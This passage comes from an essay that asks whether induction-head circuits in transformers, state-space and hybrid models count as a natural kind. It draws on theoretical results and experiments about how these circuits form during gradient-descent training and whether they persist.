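The proof turns the task into a problem about messages. Alice has a list of k bits, and Bob wants the bit at one place in the list. If Alice doesn't know which place, and only she can send a message, she must send at least k bits. Now suppose that Alice's bits are 1, 0 and 1, and Bob wants the second. Bob puts a "?" before that bit, a 0 before each of the others and another "?" at the end:

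0 1 ? 0 0 1 ?

The token that followed the earlier "?" is 0, the bit Bob wants, so a network that solves the induction task also solves Bob's problem. In a single layer, the attention output at the last position is a weighted average in which each term depends on one earlier token. Alice can therefore add up the terms for her own bits and send Bob the totals, which takes a number of bits proportional to hmp. If hmp were too small, she would send fewer bits than the minimum of k. Alice can't do this with two layers, because by the second layer the vector at each of her bits may depend on the symbol Bob put before it.

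The theorem holds for any token embeddings, position encodings and final output function, so it would still apply if position were encoded in a better way. But it covers only perfect performance on every possible sequence, and the hmp it requires at ordinary lengths is small. The small models that Aoyama and colleagues trained had 8 heads per layer and an embedding dimension of 768. With 16-bit numbers, hmp for one such layer is about 98,000, while the proof requires no more than about 500 for a context of 1,024 tokens.

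The size bound therefore does not explain why one-layer models of ordinary size fail to learn induction. The argument about attention scores is more useful, because it shows that a first-layer head cannot have the required attention pattern. A one-layer model would need a different mechanism for induction, which gradient descent may not find.

### What two layers can represent

An induction head of order k attends most to positions whose k preceding tokens match the last k tokens of the text. Ekbote and colleagues (2025) proved in *What One Cannot, Two Can* that a two-layer transformer with one head per layer can represent such a head for any k. The best earlier constructions needed a third layer or more heads.

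Suppose that k is 2 and the text is A B C ... A B, so that the model should predict C. At C, the first head gives weight 1/4 to the previous token, B, and 3/4 to the one before that, A, and writes the resulting mixture. The unequal weights preserve the order, since B A would give 1/4 A and 3/4 B. An MLP between the layers computes the same mixture for the end of the text, with weight 1/4 on the current token, B, and 3/4 on the one before it, A. The second head compares the two mixtures and attends to C because they match. For larger k, the weights are proportional to successive powers of 3.

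The proof assumes relative position encodings, an MLP, layer normalisation (a standard rescaling of vectors) and attention scores that can grow without limit, so that the best match gets all the weight. The embedding dimension is 6S + 3 for a vocabulary of S tokens, which would be more than 300,000 for GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257. The construction shows what two layers can do, but language models must store the information more compactly.

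A proof that a circuit is possible does not show that training will find it. Ekbote and colleagues proved that gradient descent reaches the solution for k = 1, but only in a reduced model that starts with most of the circuit in place. In that model, training sets the first layer's position weights and then a single number that scales the second layer's attention. They also trained a two-layer model on sequences where each token depended on the previous three. Its first head attended to only those three positions, with more weight on the more distant ones, much as in the construction.

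### Mixing each key with the one before

One-layer and two-layer models differ in many ways, so the absence of induction heads from one-layer models is weak evidence about the cause. Olsson and colleagues therefore changed only the keys. They gave each head a trainable number α and replaced the key k<sub>j</sub> at position j with

σ(α) k<sub>j</sub> + (1 − σ(α)) k<sub>j−1</sub>

where σ(α) lies between 0 and 1. If σ(α) is close to 0, the key at "Voss" is almost the same as the ordinary key for "Mira". A later query from "Mira" can then match it without help from an earlier head.

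One-layer models with mixed keys developed the in-context learning that ordinary one-layer models lack. Models with two or more layers developed it earlier in training than usual, and their induction heads also formed earlier. Ordinary one-layer models therefore seem to fail because their keys carry no information about the neighbouring token, not because they are shallow in some more general way. The earlier onset also suggests that deeper models normally can't develop in-context learning until the first half of the circuit has formed. Olsson and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions about large models, where other mechanisms may contribute to in-context learning.

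The result is mixed evidence for the cluster. Several properties changed together when one feature of the architecture changed, as expected if that feature helps keep them together. But the rest of the cluster also appeared in the one-layer models, which had no earlier layer for an induction head to read from, so it can occur without the two-part composition.

### Copying in state-space models

A later experiment made almost the same change in a very different architecture. A recurrent network keeps a state of fixed size and updates it at each new token, instead of keeping a key and a value for every earlier token. Mamba, a state-space model, and RWKV are modern networks of this type. Each Mamba layer also contains a short convolution, which mixes the vector at each position with the vectors at the few positions before it (three by default).

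Arora, Rathi and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic evaluation of Transformers and state space models*, trained small networks of seven designs on associative recall. A typical sequence is A 2 C 3 F 9 D 1 C, where the letters are keys, the numbers are values and the answer is 3. Mamba failed when its convolution covered only the current token, but its performance improved sharply when the convolution also covered the previous one. Mixed attention keys had given the transformer the same access to the previous token.

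The researchers then looked for where each network connects a key with its value. They corrupted the "C" in the input and restored the original vectors one position at a time, just before the second layer. If restoring the vector at "3" recovers the answer, that position must hold a record of "C". The table gives the probability of the right answer, in per cent, for the widest models. Based alternates short convolutions with a simplified form of attention, and DeltaNet is another recurrent design.

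| Design | No corruption | Restored at the value ("3") | Restored at the query (last "C") |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary attention | 100.0 | 100.0 | 4.3 |
| Based | 98.5 | 98.5 | 7.1 |
| Mamba | 90.3 | 5.4 | 90.3 |
| DeltaNet | 84.8 | 0.5 | 84.7 |

Mamba had apparently finished the task within its first layer. Arora and colleagues found that the convolution in that layer carried information about the key forward, but usually one step further than in a transformer. In nine of the ten Mamba models that had learned the task, the information about "C" went to "F", the next key, and in the other it went to "3", the value of "C". They still count this as induction, because the network first associates the key with the value and then retrieves the pair.

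The same displacement occurs in a Mamba model trained on ordinary text. *Towards Universality* (2024) traced the model's copying by replacing activations along chosen paths. For a sequence A B ... A, the convolution combined A and B at the position after B, and the state in layer 17 of 24 then carried the result. The paper calls this "off by one" and leaves it unexplained. Two studies found the displacement with different data and methods, so it is probably not an accident of one training set.

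Arora and colleagues also designed a task in which keys and values need not be adjacent. Mamba reached 93.4 per cent on this task without any short convolution. Restoring the vector at the value then recovered most of its performance, as in a transformer. Mamba can therefore develop the standard two-layer arrangement on some tasks when it lacks the shorter route.

The limit on single layers is also specific to attention. *Revisiting associative recall in modern recurrent models* (2025) reports that one-layer recurrent networks solved a recall task on which one-layer attention stalled. The attention model's loss still showed a sudden bump like the one that accompanies induction heads, but its accuracy barely changed. A bump in the loss is therefore not enough to show that the circuit has formed.

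Evidence from larger recurrent models is less specific to induction. Bick, Xing and Gu (2025), in *Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models*, compared the transformer Llama-3.1-8B with Falcon-Mamba-7B on multiple-choice questions. In both models, one group of heads summarised each answer option at its last token, and a later group retrieved the right summary. Both models kept their accuracy after the researchers pruned them and restricted the critical heads to these two roles. Llama needed one retrieving head to reach 98 per cent of its normal score, but Falcon-Mamba needed four to reach 86 per cent. Falcon-Mamba's heads spread their weight over neighbouring tokens instead of concentrating it on one.

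Bick and colleagues conclude that the two architectures share a mechanism and attribute Arora and colleagues' contrary result to the use of shallow models and artificial tasks. Their evidence supports a common two-stage form, but it does not establish that Falcon-Mamba contains induction heads, because summarising an answer option is different from recording the preceding token. A third model in their study, Llamba, had the relevant heads in the same layers as Llama, but it is not an independent case because its makers had trained it to imitate Llama.

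*Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* (2026) reports that Mamba needs longer contexts than transformers before induction emerges. It measures induction by the similarity of recurrent states at matching positions, which shows that the model recognises a repetition but not that it copies what came next.

### Models that combine attention with recurrence

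Many recent language models place a few attention layers among a larger number of recurrent ones. In *Some Attention is All You Need for Retrieval*, Michalak and Abreu (2025) removed the attention from three of these hybrid models, and the models' accuracy at retrieving information from the prompt fell to zero. When they kept 15 per cent of the attention heads, retrieval remained nearly perfect. They conclude that retrieval depends exclusively on attention, but removing attention can show only that it is necessary, and the recurrent layers might be necessary too.

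In *Who Asks, Who Answers*, Zeng, Feng and Chen (2026) gave hybrid models, which combine recurrent and attention layers, a list of eight pairs such as "mango=wood" and asked about one of them. Removing the earliest recurrent layer reduced accuracy to 5 per cent or less, even with all the attention layers intact. A later block of recurrent layers prepared the query for the attention layer after it. When the researchers copied that block's output at the final position from a prompt asking about "banana" into one asking about "ginger", Qwen3.5-9B gave the value for "banana" in 99 per cent of cases.

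The block is partly interchangeable between separately trained families. Qwen3.5 and Granite-4.0 use different recurrent designs, but when Qwen's block replaced the one in a Granite model, with neither model's weights changed, the Granite model answered 92 to 94 per cent of questions correctly. This is strong evidence that the two blocks perform the same function.

Recurrent layers can also do some of the retrieving. Kale, Baser and Vishwanath (2026), in *The Key Handoff*, studied questions that require two lookups, such as finding a ball's location from its owner's. In the hybrid Nemotron-H, attention made up only 4 of the 28 layers that move information between positions, but it did 95 per cent of the work of turning the first lookup's result into an answer when the answers were numbers, and 86 per cent when they were places. In four of the seven hybrids tested for this, recurrent layers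 after the last attention layer could also look up a fact in their own memory. Writing a different fact into that memory multiplied the odds of the corresponding answer by 1.3 to 2.7.

These mechanisms all differ somewhat from the standard induction circuit. In Zeng and colleagues' prompts, the last token is not the key, so a model of any architecture has to bring the key forward before searching for it. The standard circuit has no such step because its query comes from the current token.

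### Matched runs of three architectures

Most of these comparisons mix differences in architecture with differences in data and training. In *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) removed most of the other differences. They trained a Pythia transformer, a Mamba model and an RWKV model from each of six seeds. All the models had between 130 and 169 million parameters and saw the same text in the same order for 4,000 steps.

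All three designs went through the same phases. Their predictions first followed the overall frequency of each word, then the statistics of longer and longer sequences of words in the training text. From step 80 on, the probabilities that any two models gave to a set of test words correlated at 0.93 or higher, even when their architectures differed. Michaelov and colleagues suggest that the task of predicting the next word may be the decisive factor.

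The timing law that Aoyama and colleagues fitted predicts that induction heads start to form in these transformers at about 780 steps. The designs still agreed closely after that point, so either the other two had developed something comparable to induction heads or the test could not detect the difference. The second explanation is quite plausible, because the test words came from single sentences with no capitalised word after the first, which excludes most names and leaves little to copy. The high correlation therefore supports a claim about general behaviour, but it is weak evidence about copying and no evidence about circuits.

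*Towards Universality* compared the internal features of Pythia and Mamba models. For each Pythia feature, it found the Mamba feature whose activity correlated most strongly with it. The average correlation was 0.74, compared with 0.76 between two Pythia models with different seeds, so changing the architecture made little more difference than changing the seed. The best matches were mostly simple features that respond to a single token. The paper reports similar results for RWKV but does not trace a copying circuit in it.

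### A narrow or a broad description

Whether these models contain the same circuit depends on how one describes it. On a narrow description, the cluster includes an attention head that attends to the previous token and supplies an induction head with its keys. Mamba cannot have this cluster because it has no attention heads. On a broad description, the network combines neighbouring tokens and later retrieves the combination by matching part of it, which both Mamba and transformers with mixed keys do.

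Under the narrow description, the architecture explains a good deal, including why the circuit needs two layers and why some transformers cannot have the position-based version. But some of this is true by definition, such as the fact that a model without attention heads lacks a previous-token head. The architecture also holds the cluster together only within one family of designs, and the prevalence of that family reflects engineers' choices.

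If the cluster is described broadly, it extends to other architectures, but different components perform the same function in each. An attention head combines neighbouring tokens in a standard transformer, while a convolution does so in Mamba. Mamba has no attention, so attention cannot explain what it has in common with transformers.

The designs are alike at a more abstract level, since each has some way to mix neighbouring positions and some way to search by content. The mixed keys and the wider convolution both made recall possible by adding a way to mix neighbouring positions, so the shared requirement is a real causal regularity. But it follows largely from the task, since any system that finds B by matching A has to store the two together somewhere. It also supports fewer inferences. A researcher who knew the transformer circuit and searched for a record of A at the position of B would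 have failed in nine of Arora and colleagues' ten successful Mamba models.

The narrow description is therefore the better basis for a kind, even though it covers fewer systems. Boyd's theory allows a kind whose properties cluster only under certain conditions, and "in transformers with at least two attention layers" is a clear condition. In such models, a researcher can expect an induction head to depend on information from an earlier layer. Keeping position encodings out of the residual stream narrows the possibilities further, whereas the data and the objective do not. In designs like GPT-2's, where position encodings enter the residual stream, both versions of the circuit remain possible.

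Even within this range, the architecture allows the cluster but is not enough to produce it. Aoyama and colleagues trained two-layer networks with the usual kind of attention on text with too little repetition, and no induction heads formed. Boyd includes limits on how a body can develop among the causes that keep a species' traits clustered, so a constraint can be part of a homeostatic mechanism, though other causes must act within it.

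The architecture also stays fixed throughout training, so whatever it excludes remains excluded. But it does not keep a circuit in place, because an architecture that allows an induction head also allows the head's weights to drift until the head stops working.

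## The dynamics of gradient descent

The architecture, data and objective allow more than one circuit for continuing a repeated sequence. Each small step of gradient descent depends only on what lowers the loss from the current weights, not on a comparison of the finished circuits. One circuit may form in nearly every run because the first steps towards it lower the loss slightly, while another that would work perfectly once complete may never form if none of the small steps towards it helps. Separate runs could therefore produce the same circuit because it is easy to reach in small steps, as well as because it works well once complete.

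### Three parts that need one another

Each half of the induction circuit contributes little to copying without the other. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues intervened during training to find out which parts have to be in place before the circuit can form.

Their networks had two attention-only layers. Each training sequence showed two handwritten characters with their labels, then one of the characters again for the network to label. The researchers redrew the labels at random for every sequence, so memorising them was useless. The network first learned to pick one of the two labels in the sequence, which is right half the time, and stayed at 50 per cent accuracy for a long time. Then the loss dropped suddenly, accuracy rose to 99.99 per cent and induction heads appeared.

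A small calculation shows how such a plateau can arise. Suppose a model's output is the product of three adjustable numbers a, b and c, and the target is 1. With the loss ½(1 − abc)², gradient descent changes a at the rate

da/dt = (1 − abc) × bc

and changes b and c in the same way. If all three start at 0.1, then bc is only 0.01 and a barely moves. But as each number grows, it speeds up the other two. They need about 5 units of time to get from 0.1 to 0.2, and only about 2.5 to get from 0.2 to 0.4. If b and c are instead held at 1 from the beginning, the rate for a becomes 1 − a. It is then fastest at the start, and the plateau disappears.

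Singh and colleagues applied this idea to a network with one active head in its second layer. They fixed, or "clamped", some of its activations throughout training at the values a finished circuit would produce, and let the network learn the rest.

| What the researchers supplied | How the network learned the rest |
|---|---|
| Nothing | A long plateau, then a drop in loss over about 200,000 iterations |
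| The first layer's attention to the previous token | Much the same |
| The whole first layer | A sharper drop, over about 75,000 iterations |
| The copying of the label to the output | A short plateau, then a drop over about 50,000 iterations |
| The first layer and the copying | Almost smoothly |
| The whole matching operation, including the first layer | Smoothly, with no plateau |

The paper concludes that three parts interact: the first layer copies each token to the next position, the second layer matches query to key, and the label is copied to the output. Earlier researchers had mostly assumed that copying the label was easy. The experiments show that each part learns slowly while the others are weak, but they do not establish that the parts must form in a fixed order. The parts also respond to different features of the data. Increasing the number of character classes slowed the matching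 but not the label copying, while increasing the number of labels slowed the label copying but not the matching.

On Boyd's account, the properties of a natural kind can cluster because the presence of some makes the others more likely. Each part of the circuit that forms strengthens the gradient for the rest, so a network is unlikely to stay for long with only some of them. This is a reason to expect the attention pattern, the copying and the composition to appear together and abruptly. The reason is strongest in a task like this one, where the parts are of little use on their own.

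### Nineteen quantities, of which three grow

In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) worked out the path of training mathematically for a similar task. The network receives N item-label pairs, followed by one of the items, and must output that item's label. It has two attention layers with one head each and a final linear layer. To simplify the analysis, the researchers merged each head's query and key matrices into one and had each layer append its output to the residual stream instead of adding it. If each item is a list of D numbers, the network has 28D² weights, or 280,000 when D is 100.

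They proved that training changes only 19 independent quantities in this network, however large D and N are. The proof assumes that all weights start at zero, that each step follows the gradient averaged over all possible data, and that the data have no preferred direction. Rotating or reflecting all the items and labels together doesn't change the distribution of the data, so it can't change the average gradient either.

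A block of four weights that compares two-number items with each other has average gradients g<sub>11</sub>, g<sub>12</sub>, g<sub>21</sub> and g<sub>22</sub>. Reversing the sign of every item's first number reverses the signs of g<sub>12</sub> and g<sub>21</sub>, but the average gradient can't change, so both must be zero. Swapping the two numbers in every item swaps g<sub>11</sub> and g<sub>22</sub>, so these must be equal, which reduces the four gradients to one. Similar arguments reduce the first layer to 3 quantities, the second to 12 and the output layer to 4. Because the weights start at zero and every step changes only these quantities, they keep this simple form throughout training.

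When Muşat and colleagues trained such networks, only three of the 19 quantities grew large. The first makes the first layer attend from each label to the item before it. The second makes the second layer match the final item with what the first layer retrieved, and the third sends the resulting label to the output. Together, the three form an induction head. When the researchers held the other 16 at zero, the head formed in almost the same way, slightly sooner.

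They also proved the order in which the three emerge, under the further assumptions that only these three can change, all the input vectors are at right angles to one another, and the final item always comes from the last pair. The connection to the output emerges first, in time proportional to N. The matching emerges next and the attention to the previous item last, both in time proportional to N².

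The order follows from what an untrained network already does. At first, each layer attends equally to every position up to the current one. The average of everything in the context includes the correct label, so sending that average to the output lowers the loss a little. The second layer can then start to learn, because the untrained first layer acts as a very weak previous-token head. At the fifth label, the first layer averages ten tokens, so the fifth item makes up a tenth of the result. That item makes up only a twelfth at the sixth label, and it is absent at the first four labels, which come before it. The second layer can therefore learn to attend to the label where the final item is most strongly present. Once it does, the first layer receives a strong gradient toward attending to the preceding item.

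The same reasoning suggests why training builds this circuit and not the position-based one. A position-based circuit would need two of the 19 quantities, one for attending to an earlier copy of the current item and one for stepping from that copy's position to the neighbouring label, and neither became large. At the final item, an untrained first layer collects the positions of all the pairs equally, so its output does not indicate which position is right. The position-based circuit therefore has no signal to build on at the start, whereas the key-shifting circuit has a weak one. Muşat and colleagues do not make this comparison, and it holds only for their simplified task. In that task, though, the path of training favours one of two circuits that the data and the objective do not distinguish.

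Other parts of the theory fit language models less well. For large N, doubling the number of pairs makes the circuit take about four times as long to emerge, but under the timing law for language models, longer contexts reduce the number of updates needed. This is probably because an extra pair in this task is only a distraction, while a longer stretch of real text contains more repeats to learn from. The order can also differ, as in the four small language models that Wang and colleagues studied, where previous-token heads began to form a stage before induction heads. In ordinary text, knowing the last two tokens helps to predict the next one even without an induction head, so a previous-token head probably has other uses there.

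### Symmetries in the data and the invariant manifold

Several of the same researchers later extended the argument to a much wider range of tasks. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (Musat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2026) covers any task in which a model completes a short block of tokens using other short blocks scattered through the context. These include copying after a single match, matching longer strings, and looking up one item to find which to look up next.

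In the theory, each common token has a usual partner, as "Turing" is the usual partner of "Alan" in books on computer science. Rare tokens have no partner, and none occurs in more than one sequence. The data distribution has two symmetries. Swapping one pair of partners for another throughout the data, say "Alan Turing" for "Marie Curie", leaves the distribution unchanged, because the theory treats all such pairs as interchangeable. Shifting the positions of all the blocks also leaves it unchanged, because the gaps between blocks are random.

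Suppose a network's attention and output weights use only operations that respect these symmetries. The network can then compare a token with itself or with its usual partner, and a position with itself or with one a few places earlier. It can do this with the original tokens or with anything an earlier head has retrieved. The proof has four steps.

1. Exchanging partners or shifting positions leaves every attention score in this network unchanged, because the scores depend only on relations that the change preserves.
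2. The network's output therefore changes in the same way as the correct answer, and the loss stays the same.
3. Since the change also preserves the distribution of the data, the average gradient must be the same before and after it.
4. A gradient that stays the same under all such changes can only strengthen or weaken the permitted operations. It cannot, for example, link "Alan" to "Curie" without linking every other common token to all its non-partners in the same way, and the theory's assumptions about the token vectors rule out that uniform link.

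A step along the average gradient therefore produces another network of the same sort. These networks form an invariant manifold, a region of parameter space that training never leaves if it starts there.

The manifold has 28 dimensions for a network with two layers, one head in each layer and blocks of two tokens. When Musat and colleagues trained such a network, only four of the manifold's 28 coordinates grew appreciably.

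| Coordinate | Layer | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| α | First | Attends to the preceding token |
| β | Second | Matches the current token with what the first layer retrieved |
| γ | Output | Predicts the token that the second layer retrieved |
| δ | Output | Predicts the current token's usual partner |

The coordinates α, β and γ make up an induction head and produce in-context learning, while δ produces in-weights learning. To check this, the researchers removed everything except chosen coordinates from a trained network. With only α, β and γ left, the network correctly completed 75 per cent of new pairs, compared with 77 per cent before the removal. When any one of these three was also removed, it completed at most 5 per cent. With only δ left, it recalled 99 per cent of the memorised pairs but completed only 1 per cent of the new ones.

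### How memorised associations slow the circuit down

In these experiments δ grew first, since a single coordinate is enough to recall every usual partner. This slows the other three. Let f<sub>r</sub> be the proportion of questions about rare tokens, which the network can't memorise. Let f<sub>v</sub> be the proportion of questions about common tokens in which the right answer is not the usual partner, as when "Baker" follows "Alan" in a text about the number theorist Alan Baker. Memory then gives the right answer in a proportion (1 − f<sub>r</sub>)(1 − f<sub>v</sub>) of cases. In those cases the loss is already close to zero, so they contribute almost nothing to the gradient for an induction head. Musat and colleagues proved that memorising multiplies this gradient by

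f<sub>r</sub> + (1 − f<sub>r</sub>)f<sub>v</sub>

If both proportions are 0.1, memory handles 0.9 × 0.9, or 81 per cent, of the questions, and the factor is 0.19. If that factor applied equally to α, β and γ from the start of training, the circuit would take about five times as long to form. With half the questions about rare tokens and f<sub>v</sub> still at 0.1, the factor rises to 0.55. If both proportions are zero, the factor is zero, and once a network has memorised every pair, developing an induction head would not reduce its loss any further.

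Burstiness has the opposite effect. If the relevant pair occurs b times in the context, the gradient for the induction head is about b times as large, provided that irrelevant pairs greatly outnumber relevant ones. This is because each copy of the relevant pair pushes α, β and γ in the same direction, while the effects of the irrelevant pairs cancel out on average.

These results help explain why rarer classes and burstier sequences both favoured in-context learning in Chan and colleagues' image experiments. The factor for memorising is exact only in the limit of perfect memory and a very large vocabulary. It also assumes that the usual partner of the token in question does not appear elsewhere in the context. The program that generated the training data did not enforce this, and the resulting error grows with the number of pairs in the context and shrinks with the number of common tokens,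 of which the experiments had only 16.

### What the theorem assumes

The proof that training stays on the manifold rests on six assumptions, three about the data and three about the network.

- Pairs of common tokens are interchangeable, and common tokens have no other correlations.
- Each block has its own random position.
- Rare tokens get new random vectors for every sequence.
- The vectors for common tokens and for positions are at right angles. Those for common tokens also have equal lengths and average to zero.
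- Each head has one trainable matrix in place of separate query and key matrices.
- What a head writes to the residual stream is a fixed transformation of what it reads, and different heads write to separate parts of the stream.

The theorem also concerns the gradient averaged over all possible data, whereas real training estimates the gradient from one batch at a time.

The least realistic assumption is that tokens are interchangeable. In real language, "the" and "Turing" differ in far more than which tokens usually follow them. The assumption is reasonable for surnames and variable names, where copying helps prediction most. The main simplification of the network is holding fixed what the heads write, and Musat and colleagues only sketch how to remove it.

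Merging the query and key matrices can change the path of training, even though attention scores depend only on their product. *High-Dimensional Learning Dynamics of Attention-Indexed Models* (Xu, Sagitova and colleagues, 2026) shows that training one merged matrix directly can leave a network stuck in a state where it has learned nothing useful. If the merged matrix is the product of a smaller matrix and its transpose, training escapes that state automatically. With separate query and key matrices, it escapes under certain conditions. The coordinates of the manifold could therefore be right for ordinary transformers even if the predicted timing is wrong.

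Some evidence suggests that the coordinates are useful beyond the simplest case. Musat and colleagues used AdamW to train a five-layer network on a task that requires two look-ups in a row. They kept only the part of its weights that lay on the manifold, then removed coordinates one at a time as long as the loss stayed low. The remaining coordinates formed a readable circuit, including a few that were not strictly necessary but slightly improved accuracy by reducing attention to irrelevant tokens.

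### One circuit in three places

A deeper network has several places where the same circuit can form. In a network with three layers and one head in each, an induction circuit can use any two of the three heads.

| Coordinates | Layer that attends to the preceding token | Layer that matches and retrieves |
|---|---|---|
| α, β, γ | 1 | 2 |
| α, β′, γ′ | 1 | 3 |
| α′, β″, γ′ | 2 | 3 |

Musat and colleagues trained several thousand of these networks to see which circuit would form. They used only rare tokens, so that memorising could not help. Each network started with β and β″ at random values between 0 and 0.6 and every other coordinate at zero. After training, the researchers tested each of the three circuits by itself and recorded the one with the lowest loss.

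The initial values determined which layers the circuit formed in. Sharp boundaries separated the starting points that led to a circuit in layers 2 and 3 from those that led to one in layers 1 and 2 or layers 1 and 3, so a small change in one initial value could move the circuit to different layers. The change between the latter two circuits was gradual. They share the first-layer head, and improving that head improves both.

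The initial strength of a circuit's own parts often doesn't predict whether it will form. A large initial β″ favours the circuit in layers 2 and 3, which contains it, but a large β favours the circuit in layers 1 and 3 even though β is not part of that circuit. The circuit in layers 1 and 2 seems to need both values to be large. Musat and colleagues suggest that a large β″ strengthens the circuit in layers 2 and 3, which then holds back the one in layers 1 and 3 and makes it easier for the one in layers 1 and 2 to form.

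The experiment always produced an induction circuit, but it could hardly have produced anything else, because after every step the researchers reset everything except the seven coordinates that the three circuits use. The two-layer experiments are better evidence that the dynamics favour one type of circuit, because all 19 or 28 coordinates were free to grow and the same three did the copying.

Singh and colleagues found a similar element of chance among heads within a layer. They trained their network eight times from the same initial weights, each time with only one of its eight second-layer heads active. Every head learned the task, but some took longer than others. The head that learned fastest alone was also the first to emerge, and the strongest, when all eight trained together. The researchers compare this to a race. The rest of the order did not match, since the second head to emerge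 in the full network was among the slower ones when trained alone.

*Can Capability Enhancement be Localized?* (2026) proves that the same pattern occurs in a much simpler model with three heads. The loss depends only on the heads' combined output, so dividing a feature among them in any proportion would give the same loss. Gradient descent still concentrates each feature in a single head from almost any set of sufficiently small random starting weights. Those weights determine which head, and several features may end up in the same one.

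So the dynamics favour a type of circuit, but its location depends on chance, which matches the comparisons between seeds. In larger models, the initial weights may not fix the location permanently. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) reports that, in three models of about a billion parameters, the set of heads that perform induction changed substantially during a single run. Induction heads can still be a kind, because their position in the network was never part of the cluster. A researcher can expect to find the circuit in a new run, but has to search for the heads that make it up.

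### Staying on the manifold and returning to it

Invariance guarantees only that weights that start on a manifold stay on it during training. A homeostatic mechanism must also correct disturbances, as a thermostat brings a room back to the set temperature after someone opens a window. A manifold does this if it is attracting, which means that weights that start near it or drift off it move towards it.

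A loss with two weights, x and y, shows the difference:

L = (x − 1)² + cy²

This loss is the same for y and −y. On the line y = 0, the gradient therefore has no component in the y direction, and training that starts on the line stays on it for any value of c. With a step size of 0.1, each step multiplies y by 1 − 0.2c, so a deviation from the line shrinks by 20 per cent per step if c is 1 and grows by 20 per cent if c is −1. The symmetry therefore does not determine whether training that starts near the line moves towards it or away from it.

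Musat and colleagues prove that their manifold is invariant, but they say they show attraction only in experiments. The gap is important because real training starts from random weights, which almost certainly lie off the manifold. In their experiments, the weights of a two-layer network became more closely aligned with the manifold during training. This is encouraging, but alignment could also increase without any attraction if the part of the weights on the manifold grew and the rest stayed the same. The three-layer experiment cannot settle whether the manifold attracts the weights, because the researchers put the weights back on it after every step.

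In *Optimization Dynamics of Equivariant and Augmented Neural Networks*, Nordenfors, Ohlsson and Flinth (2023) study the same gap in networks trained on every rotated or shifted version of each image. Under certain conditions, the networks that respect the symmetry form an invariant set. But a solution that is stable while the weights stay in this set can be unstable when they are free to leave it.

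Nordenfors and Flinth (2025) proved in *Data Augmentation and Regularization for Learning Group Equivariance* that the symmetric set becomes attracting if the loss includes a strong enough penalty that grows with distance from the set. They tested this on small image networks that started close to the set and trained on handwritten digits in all four orientations. The weights stayed close with a penalty of 1 but drifted away with a penalty of 0.0001, even though the data had the required symmetry. Ordinary weight decay also shrinks deviations of this sort, which may be part of the reason Bali and colleagues found that heads were more stable across runs with weight decay. But nobody has shown that typical amounts are enough to make the manifold for induction attracting.

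Noise in the gradient is another possible source of attraction. Suppose a weight is multiplied by either 1.5 or 0.5 at each step, with equal probability. Its expected value never changes, but one step of each sort leaves only 75 per cent of it, so over a long run it almost certainly shrinks towards zero. Chen, Kunin and colleagues (2023), in *Stochastic Collapse*, show that training on small random batches can have this effect near an invariant set. With a single weight and the set at zero, the set attracts when

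L″(0) + ½D″(0) > 0

where L″ is the curvature of the loss and D″ measures how quickly the noise grows with distance from the set. The noise is proportional to the learning rate divided by the batch size. If it is strong enough, the set can attract even when it lies on a ridge.

This mechanism is unlikely to work for the induction manifold. The sets that Chen, Kunin and colleagues studied consist of networks in which a neuron has only zero weights or two neurons are identical. The architecture makes these sets invariant for every batch, so noise does not push the weights off a set once they are on it. The induction manifold is invariant only for the average gradient. One batch may contain "Alan Turing" more often than "Marie Curie", and a step on that batch moves the weights off the manifold.

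Even proof that the manifold attracts the weights would not show that training holds the cluster together, because a network with all its weights at zero also lies on the manifold, as does one that only memorises. Training would also have to return the weights to the part of the manifold where α, β and γ are all large.

### Whether the optimizer is a separate cause

If symmetries of the data and the architecture confine the gradient, gradient descent may add nothing of its own. The proof requires only that each step follow the average gradient. To that extent, the dynamics are how the other causes act on the weights, and counting them as a fourth cause would count the same influence twice.

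The choice of optimizer can still matter, because most optimizers don't follow the gradient exactly. Adam scales the step for each weight separately, so it can move the weights off the manifold even when it uses the exact average gradient. In practice the difference may be small. The five-layer network trained with AdamW still contained a readable circuit, and Lavie and colleagues found that networks trained with Adam and with a noisy form of gradient descent both matched their theory of the previous-token pattern.

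The way heads develop is clearer evidence of an independent effect. *Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization* (2026) describes a simplified attention model in which gradient descent activates one head at a time. Each newly active head learns the most prominent feature not yet learned, and the loss levels off between features. Because the data determine which features are most prominent, separate runs can go through the same stages in the same order, even if the head responsible for a given stage differs between runs.

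This one-at-a-time growth depends on the optimizer. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) examines Muon, an optimizer that evens out the size of each update across directions in a weight matrix. In attention without softmax, ordinary gradient descent again enlarged one head while the others stayed near zero, but a simplified version of Muon removed this tendency. If the induction circuit forms because its parts strengthen one another from a weak start, the choice of optimizer could affect how abruptly it forms and how many heads it involves.

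It is harder to say whether the optimizer could also change the type of circuit. The weak signal that favours the key-shifting circuit comes from causal masking and the order of items and labels. An optimizer that strengthened weak directions might make this signal take effect sooner without reversing it. To test this, researchers could train the same transformer design on the same text with Adam and with Muon, from many seeds, and check whether the induction heads read from a previous-token head in both cases. GPT-2's design would be a good choice because it also allows the position-based circuit.

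## Whether anything keeps a circuit in place after it forms

After the induction circuit forms, it might fade or it might last for the rest of training. If it lasts, the causes that produced it might also maintain it by reversing any change that weakens it. Or it might last only because nothing happens to disturb it, in which case, as with Slater's faulty thermostat, its survival so far is weak evidence that it will continue to last.

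### What a restoring force would be

Let a be the strength of one part of the circuit, such as the first layer's attention to the previous token, and suppose the loss is lowest when a is 1. Near that point the loss is roughly

L = ½k(a − 1)²

where k measures how strongly the training data reward this part. With a step size of 0.1, each step of gradient descent closes a fraction 0.1k of the distance to 1. Suppose k is 1 and an unusual batch knocks a down to 0.8. The next step brings it to 0.82, and after 20 steps it is back to about 0.98. Homeostasis requires a correction of this sort, which is more than the invariance that Musat and colleagues proved for their manifold.

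The correction depends on the data. If the model moves on to text that does not reward copying, k falls to zero and, without weight decay, a stays at 0.8. Weight decay would gradually remove the circuit. If it shrank a by 0.1 per cent per step, a would fall to about 0.29 in a thousand steps. Once training stops, the weights are fixed and nothing regulates them. If an engineer damaged the induction heads of a finished model, the damage would remain.

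The formula also assumes that no other change to the weights would lower the loss further. If a better solution exists, training can move away from the circuit even while copying still helps predict the data.

### In-context learning that fades

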